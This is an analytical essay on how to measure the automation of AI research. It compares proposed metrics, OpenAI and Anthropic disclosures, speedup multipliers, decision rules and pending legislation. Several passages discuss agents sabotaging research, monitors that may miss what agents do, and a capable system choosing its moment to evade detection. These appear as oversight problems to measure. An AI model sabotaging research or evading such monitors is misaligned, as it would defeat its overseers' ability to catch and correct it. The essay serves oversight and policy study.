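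Two of the oversight metrics, red-teaming catch rates and incident counts, also need to be read together. In a red-teaming experiment, testers tell an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's environment and record how often its safeguards catch the attempt. Incident counts cover what AI systems have tried in real work, but only the attempts the company notices. For example, if safeguards catch 80% of planted attempts in the spring and the company records 8 real incidents, there were probably about 10. If safeguards catch 40% in the autumn and the company records 6, that suggests there were about 15, so real incidents have probably risen even though the recorded count fell. Both estimates assume that real sabotage is as easy to notice as planted sabotage, but a capable system that chose its own moment might be much harder to catch.

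The metric closest to the oversight gap is the proportion of AI-produced code and analysis later found to have defects, measured separately for each level of human checking. If unreviewed work had far more defects than reviewed work, a company would have good reason to review more. But the levels are hard to compare because sensible managers send the riskiest changes to human reviewers, so reviewed work might have more defects than unreviewed work even when the reviewers do their job well. Chan and colleagues think this metric takes the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight, because the company has to tag AI's work and then trace what happens to it.

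They don't combine the 14 metrics into a score, arguing that no single metric correlates perfectly with automation or its effects, but that different metrics can compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, they pair AI's part in high-stakes decisions with the defect rate. Either could rise alone without much cause for alarm, but if both rose, AI would be making more of the high-stakes decisions while its work was getting worse.

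### OpenAI's snapshot

In the September snapshot, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The snapshot's most widely repeated figure is that in mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

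An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and notes that this doesn't mean an AI did three days of human research. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total. Agent-hours are an input to research, like human hours. If OpenAI needed twice as many agent-hours to get the same results, the figure would rise to 6.2 and productivity would fall.

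Spending is also an input. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own cost may be lower. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers, so the median includes people whose jobs involve little coding.

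The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but also with a large increase in the company's compute. Researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without an agent.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remains a tiny fraction of the total. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one paragraph and make thousands of lines of code unnecessary.

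Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has picked up the questions. This is good evidence that agents solve problems researchers used to take to colleagues. Researchers may also be losing contact with colleagues, an effect that studies of AI coding tools have found.

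The snapshot's best figures measure results. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 tasks out of 100 succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 75%, but the true rate could be between 60% and 80%. Agents may well produce unclear results more often on hard tasks, so leaving those results out could inflate the success rate most on the tasks agents do worst.

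OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks, including compute. It also says that the easiest measures to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret, and that success rates would be more useful but are hard to validate.

One episode in the snapshot shows how a narrow metric can mislead. On 7 August, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking skills, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its more secure research environments. In the following week, its reinforcement learning teams (who train models by rewarding good results) gave 59.2% less computing power to Astra-class models and 17.2% more to other models. The increase offset about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only around 2%. Someone who tracked Astra alone would have reported a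 dramatic slowdown in research, although most of the lost computing power had moved to other work.

Two months later OpenAI published a measure of progress that the snapshot had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the perplexity of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. The company proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could compare with each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and that differences in how companies divide text into tokens affect the score. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later,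 differed little in perplexity, but most users would have noticed a very large difference between them because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training in between.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The headline measure for the first is the R&D Automation Index. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

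Level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 is "leads". Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at level 5.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the ratings:

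1. It sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part.
4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, assigned the level of automation.

Claude was therefore judging work it had taken part in. A model may not overrate itself, but the records might lead even an impartial judge to overrate Claude's contribution. Agents log nearly everything they do, while two researchers who settle a question at lunch may leave no record of it, and the index can only include recorded tasks.

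A share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude led 98 of the 378 finest categories, its share would be 26% by number, but only 10% by hours if those 98 were small jobs that took up a tenth of the staff's time. The choice of tasks also affects comparisons over time. If Anthropic used the July task list to rate February as well, the list included more of the work that Claude has made easier, and an index based on February's tasks would probably have risen less.

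A threshold can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose Claude could do 85% of a task unaided in February and 95% in August, and the judge counts Claude as leading a task at 90%. The share Claude can do has risen by 10 percentage points, but the task, which added nothing to the index in February, counts fully in August.

### Why a share is not a speed

A 26% share describes who does the work, so it does not measure acceleration. Claude might lead the monitoring of a training run that lasts three weeks no matter who watches it, or it might lead a coding task and finish it in a tenth of the time.

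Amdahl's law shows how little the index determines. Suppose the shares refer to the hours the work would have taken without AI, with 10% below level 3, 64% at level 3 and 26% at level 4. Work below level 3 gets no faster. The overall speedup is then

1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.64/a + 0.26/b)

where a is the speedup at level 3 and b is the speedup at level 4. The table gives results for some invented values.

| Speedup where AI collaborates | Speedup where AI leads | Overall speedup |
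|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2x | 1.3x |
| 1x | Unlimited | 1.35x |
| 2x | 5x | 2.1x |
| 3x | 10x | 2.9x |

All four rows are consistent with an index of 26%, and they cover almost all of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3x to 3x. The table also leaves out the limit set by computing power. The speedups at level 3 matter a great deal because most of the work is at that level, but the headline number excludes that level.

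The index will also stop being informative once Claude leads everything, because it will stay at 100% however much faster Claude becomes. A rising share still matters even if research doesn't speed up, because it means people do less of the work themselves and depend more on supervision.

Anthropic gives unusually specific figures on how it supervises its agents. Around 30,000 agents were running on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An online monitor checks all of their actions before they take effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that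 the monitor misses most of the dangerous things they do. The red-teaming metric that Chan and colleagues propose would help to show which explanation is right.

Safety work received about 6% of research compute in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of human time while needing less compute than training a frontier model. These figures would be more useful alongside the hours staff spend on safety.

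Outsiders can't easily compare the two companies. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would amount to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. Comparing this with OpenAI's 3.1 would require knowing how many researchers Anthropic has and whether it counts agents that are waiting. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, so later editions can at least be compared with this one if the method stays the same.

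### The three sets on the SPACE framework

The SPACE framework's five dimensions quickly show what each set of metrics leaves out, although they weren't designed for research by AI agents. The table puts each metric under the dimension it fits best, and some of the placements are debatable.

| SPACE dimension | Chan and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | None | None | None |
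| Performance | Research tests; compute efficiency; defects | Task success rates | None |
| Activity | None | Agent-workdays; spending; agents running at once; code; experiments; tokens by phase | Number of agents; number of agent decisions |
| Communication and collaboration | Mixed human and AI teams; AI's part in decisions | Requests for help from colleagues | Levels of automation, in part |
| Efficiency and flow | Researchers' time; productivity gains that staff report | Human interventions | None |
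| No SPACE dimension | Sabotage detection; misalignment tests; incidents; permissions; headcount; division of compute; capital share | Compute for Astra and other models | Monitoring; compute for safety |

OpenAI's metrics are mostly activity counts. Chan and colleagues include none, since they don't propose counting code or experiments. Anthropic's set includes two as background to its index, which rates how people and Claude divide the work and fits only loosely under collaboration.

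"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends using only a handful of metrics, covering at least three dimensions, with at least one survey measure and some tension between metrics. OpenAI's snapshot covers four dimensions if requests for help count as collaboration, and its success and intervention rates are a check on its activity counts. A company that started thousands of pointless agents would raise the 3.1 figure but would probably lower its success rate. However, the snapshot has no survey. OpenAI says that its findings match the impression "many of us have internally" that agents speed up research, but it could have surveyed the rest of its staff.

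Anthropic's September set is the weakest by these rules because it covers only one dimension properly and includes no survey. Anthropic had published survey data separately in June, when a poll of 130 research staff gave a median of about 4x. According to gentic.news, it also reported then that its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Including both results in the September set would have made the index easier to interpret. If Claude led more of the work but got no better at choosing next steps, the company would be automating routine tasks rather than judgement.

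The GovAI set covers three dimensions and includes surveys. Its 14 metrics exceed the recommended handful, but Chan and colleagues don't expect everyone to collect them all and suggest easy starting points for companies, governments and outside researchers. Their staff survey could also ask whether AI helps safety teams as much as capabilities teams. Neither company's September figures show this, and METR's complaints about Anthropic's earlier survey show how much the answer would depend on the wording.

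The mapping breaks down in several places. Agents have no job satisfaction to survey, so the satisfaction dimension can only cover the people who work with them. A researcher who spends her day correcting eight agents may be more productive but also more exhausted, and none of the three sets of metrics would detect the exhaustion. DX's "agent experience" report does question agents, but it is closer to a fault log than to a survey of well-being.

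Activity counts also stop reflecting human effort when agents do the work. Running agents takes money and computing power, so OpenAI's counts partly reflect its spending. SPACE does not cover oversight, because it was designed for work where the people doing it could be assumed to also decide whether to do it. Half of the GovAI metrics fall outside SPACE, four because they concern what AI might do against the company's wishes and three because they describe inputs.

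### Who decides what to publish

Most of the metrics on these lists exist, if at all, inside a few companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It discusses three kinds of indicator: measures of broad AI capability, tests of AI research skills, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. It concludes that the existing evidence isn't enough to forecast where automated research is heading, and that access to that evidence is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The transparency laws in force at the time didn't focus on these indicators.

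They also warn that new data may not settle the argument. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau, and the two groups made different assumptions about how research works. Anthropic's 26% is consistent with both views, and a later figure of 40% would be too. Someone who expects a plateau can say that Claude has taken over the easy quarter and that the rest will be much harder, while someone who expects rapid progress can point out that the figure was under 1% six months earlier.

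Voluntary publication also lets companies select favorable metrics. Suppose a company tracks 14 metrics that AI has not affected, each equally likely to rise or fall in a given year. About seven will rise. If the company publishes only those seven, every metric on its dashboard will be rising, and every figure will be accurate. Following SPACE's advice to use several metrics does not prevent this, because the company chooses which to publish after seeing the results.

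Chan and colleagues expect companies to report metrics selectively. Companies have good reasons to publish strong test results, which help with marketing and recruitment, and may omit weak ones. They might also publish high rates of catching sabotage. Trials that compare AI with humans could embarrass a company whatever the outcome, because a finding that AI needs human help would undermine sales claims, and a finding that it doesn't could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control.

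The September figures don't look like pure advertising, since OpenAI disclosed that agents needed help on over half of their longer successful tasks, and Anthropic that only 6% of research compute went to safety. But readers would struggle to correct for any bias, because it is hard to tell whether a company would want to push its numbers up or down. Evidence that research is accelerating may please investors, but it may also lead regulators to tighten the rules, and crossing Anthropic's own twofold threshold would oblige the company to do more.

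Figures can also lose their caveats when they are repeated. The research snapshot presented the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays with a warning about bottlenecks and an appendix on methods. OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, a post for business customers, repeats the figure to illustrate how companies can afford more work as AI improves.

Giving outsiders access has helped to some extent. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since describing how a company sped up its research might show a rival how to do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know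 which subjects the redactions cover. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

Public data also leaves out unreleased models. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x, and outsiders couldn't have calculated the higher figure. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

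A company could leave itself less room to report selectively by announcing in advance which metrics it will publish and when, and by explaining any change of method. Anthropic has done part of this by planning regular updates, and it also intends to let independent evaluators monitor the metrics from inside the company. OpenAI goes further in principle, saying that governments should require companies to track their progress publicly.

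Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics, such as the capital share and the division of compute, to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals or averages. That would protect trade secrets, but it could also keep the public from learning that one company was far ahead. If agents took up 10% of research spending at four of five equally sized companies and 50% at the fifth, the published average would be 18%, and the public would not see the 50% figure that the government had received.

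## Which decisions need one number and which need several

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report their figures to governments in confidence, which determines who sees the figures but not how they should be used. A forecaster, a regulator and a manager with a hiring budget need different things from the same data. Three invented laboratories illustrate the differences.

### Three laboratories

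Ash, Birch and Cedar start out identical. Each runs 100 experiments a month, and people spend two hours reviewing the code and analysis behind each one. One experiment in ten contains a serious error. Two hours of review catches 80% of these errors, 40 minutes catches 50%, and half an hour catches 40%. All three then adopt AI agents, but their computing power stays the same.

| | Each laboratory before | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
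|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments a month | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Human review per experiment | 2 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Errors that reviewers miss each month | 2 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Models' yearly gain on a capability index | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 10 points |

Ash and Birch can both report a multiplier of 2x if nothing else would have changed their speed. Ash's researchers spend some of the time agents save them on review. Birch has halved its total review hours, so its reviewers miss three times as many errors as Ash's. Cedar has tripled its experiments, code and agent running time, but its models improve no faster than before.

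Birch is a realistic case. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that code output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen.

The multipliers depend on assumptions about progress without AI that can't be checked from the table. If Birch could have reached 12.5 points a year just by cutting review, AI's multiplier there is only 20 ÷ 12.5, or 1.6x. If Cedar would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI because ideas are getting harder to find, its multiplier is also 2x.

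### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasters who want to know when models will score 40 points higher need only the yearly gain, which gives an answer of two years for Ash and Birch and four for Cedar. The multiplier becomes useful when they expect AI's contribution to change. If AI's help at Ash rose from 2x to 4x, they could multiply the underlying 10 points a year by four to get the new rate.

A dashboard of activity metrics would lead forecasters to the wrong laboratory, Cedar, because it has the largest increases in those metrics. There is no accepted formula for converting experiments or agent-hours into capability, so each forecaster would have to invent one, and readers might never learn what it was.

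Multipliers also mislead forecasters, mostly by seeming more precise than they are. Applying METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for Anthropic to Ash's 10 points a year puts the 40-point gain 16 to 37 months away. Past speed also may not last. If Ash doubles its experiments again, it will need 800 hours of review a month instead of 400, and Birch may discover that it has built a year's work on faulty results. Forecasters still need a multiplier, but review hours and error rates help them judge whether it will hold.

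### Triggering a safety commitment

A safety commitment needs a yes or a no, so a threshold such as Anthropic's doubling of the pace of progress is attractive. Ash and Birch would cross a twofold threshold, but Cedar wouldn't, even though its reviewers miss the most errors. Speed is a reasonable trigger if the worry is that AI will improve before anyone has prepared for it, but a poor one if the worry is that people are losing track of their own research.

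Uncertainty about the multiplier also makes the trigger's timing uncertain. METR's range runs from about 0.65 to 1.5 times its central estimate of 2x. Suppose the central estimate doubled every year and the range kept those proportions. A company that acted when the top of the range reached 2x would act about 14 months before one that waited for the bottom to reach it. If a commitment doesn't specify which end counts, the company can choose after it has seen the estimate.

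A more basic problem with dashboards is that a list of metrics doesn't trigger any action. Bodkin and colleagues ask what values of such metrics would indicate excessive risk, and point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed levels at which its published research metrics would trigger limits.

Suppose a company sets a limit for each of ten indicators, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by chance in any quarter. If the indicators are independent, a rule that lets any one of them trigger action would produce a false alarm in about 40% of quarters (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

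Stricter rules reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. The table assumes that an indicator crosses its limit 80% of the time when a problem affects it.

| Action follows if | False alarm in a quarter | Chance of catching a problem that affects all ten | Chance of catching a problem that affects only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one crosses its limit | 40% | Almost 100% | 87% |
| At least three do | 1% | Almost 100% | 6% |
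| All ten do | Almost 0% | 11% | Almost 0% |

A rule that requires three indicators to cross their limits can miss a problem that affects only one. If agents began to sabotage experiments, the count of sabotage incidents might rise while spending, code and test scores looked normal. The company would then act only if at least two other indicators crossed their limits by chance.

Counting to three also gives every indicator equal weight, so the rule is a simple composite index made of yes-or-no answers. A weighted sum is a composite index too, and it requires choosing weights, which people hope to avoid by using a dashboard. Indicators such as agent-hours, spending and lines of code tend to rise together. If all ten always rose and fell together, every rule in the table would have a 5% false alarm rate, but the company would in effect have only one indicator.

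A company can tolerate false alarms if its first response causes little disruption. For example, any one indicator could start an inquiry, and research would stop only if the inquiry decided it should. If the inquiry cleared nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of stopping by mistake would fall from 40% a quarter to 4%. The inquiry would need people who can overrule the research managers, and it would have to finish before the next model is complete.

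Bodkin and colleagues propose a different rule, a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but it doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully do. If the team fails, it stops work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything.

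The audit would suit Birch well. If nobody understood a quarter of its 200 monthly experiments, auditing ten at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. The chance of finding a single bad experiment would be only 5%, so the audit could detect a general decline in understanding but would probably miss one well-hidden act of sabotage. Understanding the experiments also doesn't guarantee safety, since a team can explain its work perfectly and still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the runaway acceleration people fear. That objection applies to their audit as much as to a multiplier.

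### Informing the public

Most people will remember at most one figure, so it matters who picks it. OpenAI reported that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work. Kahn (2026) opened his Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, by writing that agents produced "more than three days of research output" per human day, which treated running time as results. He also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours, although OpenAI had mentioned only one. Further down, he quoted OpenAI's sentence accurately and mentioned how much human help the agents still needed. Readers would have to go past the opening and finish the article to be reasonably well informed.

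OpenAI's snapshot included caveats and about a dozen measures, but no estimate of how much faster the research was going. Readers want that estimate more than any of those measures, so a journalist is likely to use whichever number looks most like it. Publishing a speedup multiplier would have made this less likely.

Someone who reads that research is going twice as fast may wrongly conclude that the next model will be twice as good, or that AI does half the work. Nobody could tell Ash from Birch by reading "2x" either. A company could fix much of this in one sentence short enough for a newspaper, for instance by saying that research is going about twice as fast as it would without AI and that people now spend 30 minutes reviewing each experiment instead of two hours.

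### Comparing companies

A multiplier compares a company with a version of itself, so it is a bad way to rank companies. Suppose a fourth laboratory raises its yearly gain from 4 points to 12. Its multiplier is 3x, higher than Ash's, but Ash's models still gain 20 points a year, so Ash's lead grows. An outside assessor who used the same index, period and treatment of computing power for every company could publish comparable multipliers, but would still need to publish the yearly gains next to them.

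Dashboards are comparable only if companies define their measures the same way. OpenAI, for example, counts managers as researchers, so a company that didn't would calculate agent-workdays per person differently. For comparing companies, a few measures with shared definitions, such as hours of human review per change, would be more useful than the dozens that each company might choose for itself.

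Publishing comparisons could affect the race between AI companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, argues that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition and make it harder to tell when the industry needs more safeguards. That is plausible, because companies that can't see their rivals' progress may assume the worst. But ranking companies by their multipliers could also push the one in second place to do what Birch did. Including review in the comparison would at least make that shortcut visible.

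### Deciding where to add staff or review

Knowing that research is going twice as fast gives a manager almost no help in choosing between adding a reviewer and adding an engineer, because the multiplier combines the parts of the work she needs to see separately.

The measures in the table of laboratories help decide whether to restore review time. Restoring two hours of review per experiment would take Birch 300 more hours a month and catch eight more errors, or about 38 hours per error. At Cedar it would take 400 more hours and catch nine more errors, or about 44 hours per error. If a missed error typically wastes a week of somebody's time, the extra review would save roughly as much time as it takes at both laboratories, and preventing an error from reaching a large training run would justify far more review. Hours per error caught is also a single number, but it has a clear unit and applies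 to a narrow decision.

Cedar also has to work out why its extra activity has achieved so little. If experiments spend days waiting for computers, more computing power might help, but more coding agents won't. If most of the new experiments are slight variations on old ones, Cedar is short of good judgement. The improvements may also be real but not yet in a finished model, in which case small test models should already be getting better. To tell these explanations apart, Cedar needs to record waiting times, the share of experiments that changed a decision, and the scores of its test models.

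Managers risk following whichever measure changes most. Cedar's managers might see the tripling of experiments as success, hire more people to run them, and make the queue longer.

### Designs between one number and many

Companies can also publish something in between.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best-known example of a range published with its method. To make such a range usable, a publisher has to state what it counts as progress, what baseline it uses, and whether the result includes growth in computing power. The main weakness of this format is that people who repeat the estimate tend to quote only the middle value.

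Reporting a multiplier with its components helps readers find the source of a disagreement. Suppose a company reports that AI has multiplied its research labour by four, that labour and computing power count equally, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Its multiplier is then 2x. A reader who thinks 0.5 is a better elasticity can recalculate and get 1.6x. Both then know that they disagree about the elasticity, which they couldn't have learned from the two multipliers alone. However, the components may be trade secrets, and a long chain of them can multiply small errors, as it did in AI 2027.

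**A multiplier for forecasting, with separate oversight metrics.** The company keeps speed and oversight separate, so faster progress can't make up for weaker review. It might require review to catch at least 70% of the errors that testers deliberately plant. If planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones, Ash would pass with 80%, while Birch (40%) and Cedar (50%) would fail regardless of their multipliers. The multiplier would then show how urgently each needs to fix its review process. If the next model is 10 points away, Birch has six months and Cedar has a year.

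This last design best fits the three laboratories, but somebody has to choose the 70%, and a company can easily pass by planting errors that are easy to catch. The design would work better if outsiders planted the errors.

### What rules and proposals ask for

OpenAI wants the law to require public reporting. Its June 2026 blueprint says that companies should publish transparency reports, with trade secrets redacted if needed, on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI itself accelerates AI development. Companies would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI, and certified outside assessors would check them periodically. In September, alongside its research snapshot, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress, and that it would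 keep publishing even without such a requirement. Three days later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, called for common measures of progress and shared standards for when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

None of these documents specifies a metric that companies would have to report. OpenAI says in the blueprint that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI, and asks CAISI to develop them quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet, including metrics for RSI, and that it compresses years of work into single sentences. This objection is strong against any rule that would stop a company at a certain level, but weaker against reporting, since companies could already publish how they divide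 their computing power or how many researchers they employ while experts argue about what the figures mean.

Others have proposed disclosure rules. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 policy measures, starting with calls for companies to publish information on trends and risks in automated research, and for Congress to pass legislation on transparency about how they manage those risks. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that specifically covers using AI to develop new models.

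California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Both laws deal mainly with published safety frameworks and incident reports, and neither sets a measure of research speed. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Rules and proposals that would restrict companies mostly use triggers other than research speed:

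| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Progress at twice its fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people | The government may seek to block the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | A pause until a new department has set safety rules |
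| Waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | A new, much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before the company may use it to develop later models |

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the draft bill would also limit action to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developers' control. Birch could eliminate its review, and the bill's test would still not be met until someone showed that a disaster was imminent.

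The superintelligence bill comes from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, neither chamber's version has become law. Regulators can check computing power far more easily than a counterfactual, but a limit on computing power goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations this year would need only a third of that next year. The faster research goes, the sooner the limit stops working. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the limit annually.

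The waiting period slows a company more when its models speed up research more, and nobody has to measure the speedup. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) includes speed limits to prevent full RSI among five principles for legislation. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the old one, and the company has to wait w days before using it. During the wait, the company does research that would have taken w/m days with the new model, so the rule sets it back w × (1 − 1/m) days. A 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days at m = 2 and 81 days at m = 10.

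Someone still has to decide which models count as much more capable. Amodei also wants a rule to block training or release when capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching safety improvements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for those thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving future AI's capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days in total. Casar wants a ban instead, according to Common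 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it isn't yet clear what form the new majority's work on AI will take, and some incoming committee leaders were already trying to protect their committees' powers by lobbying against a special AI panel.
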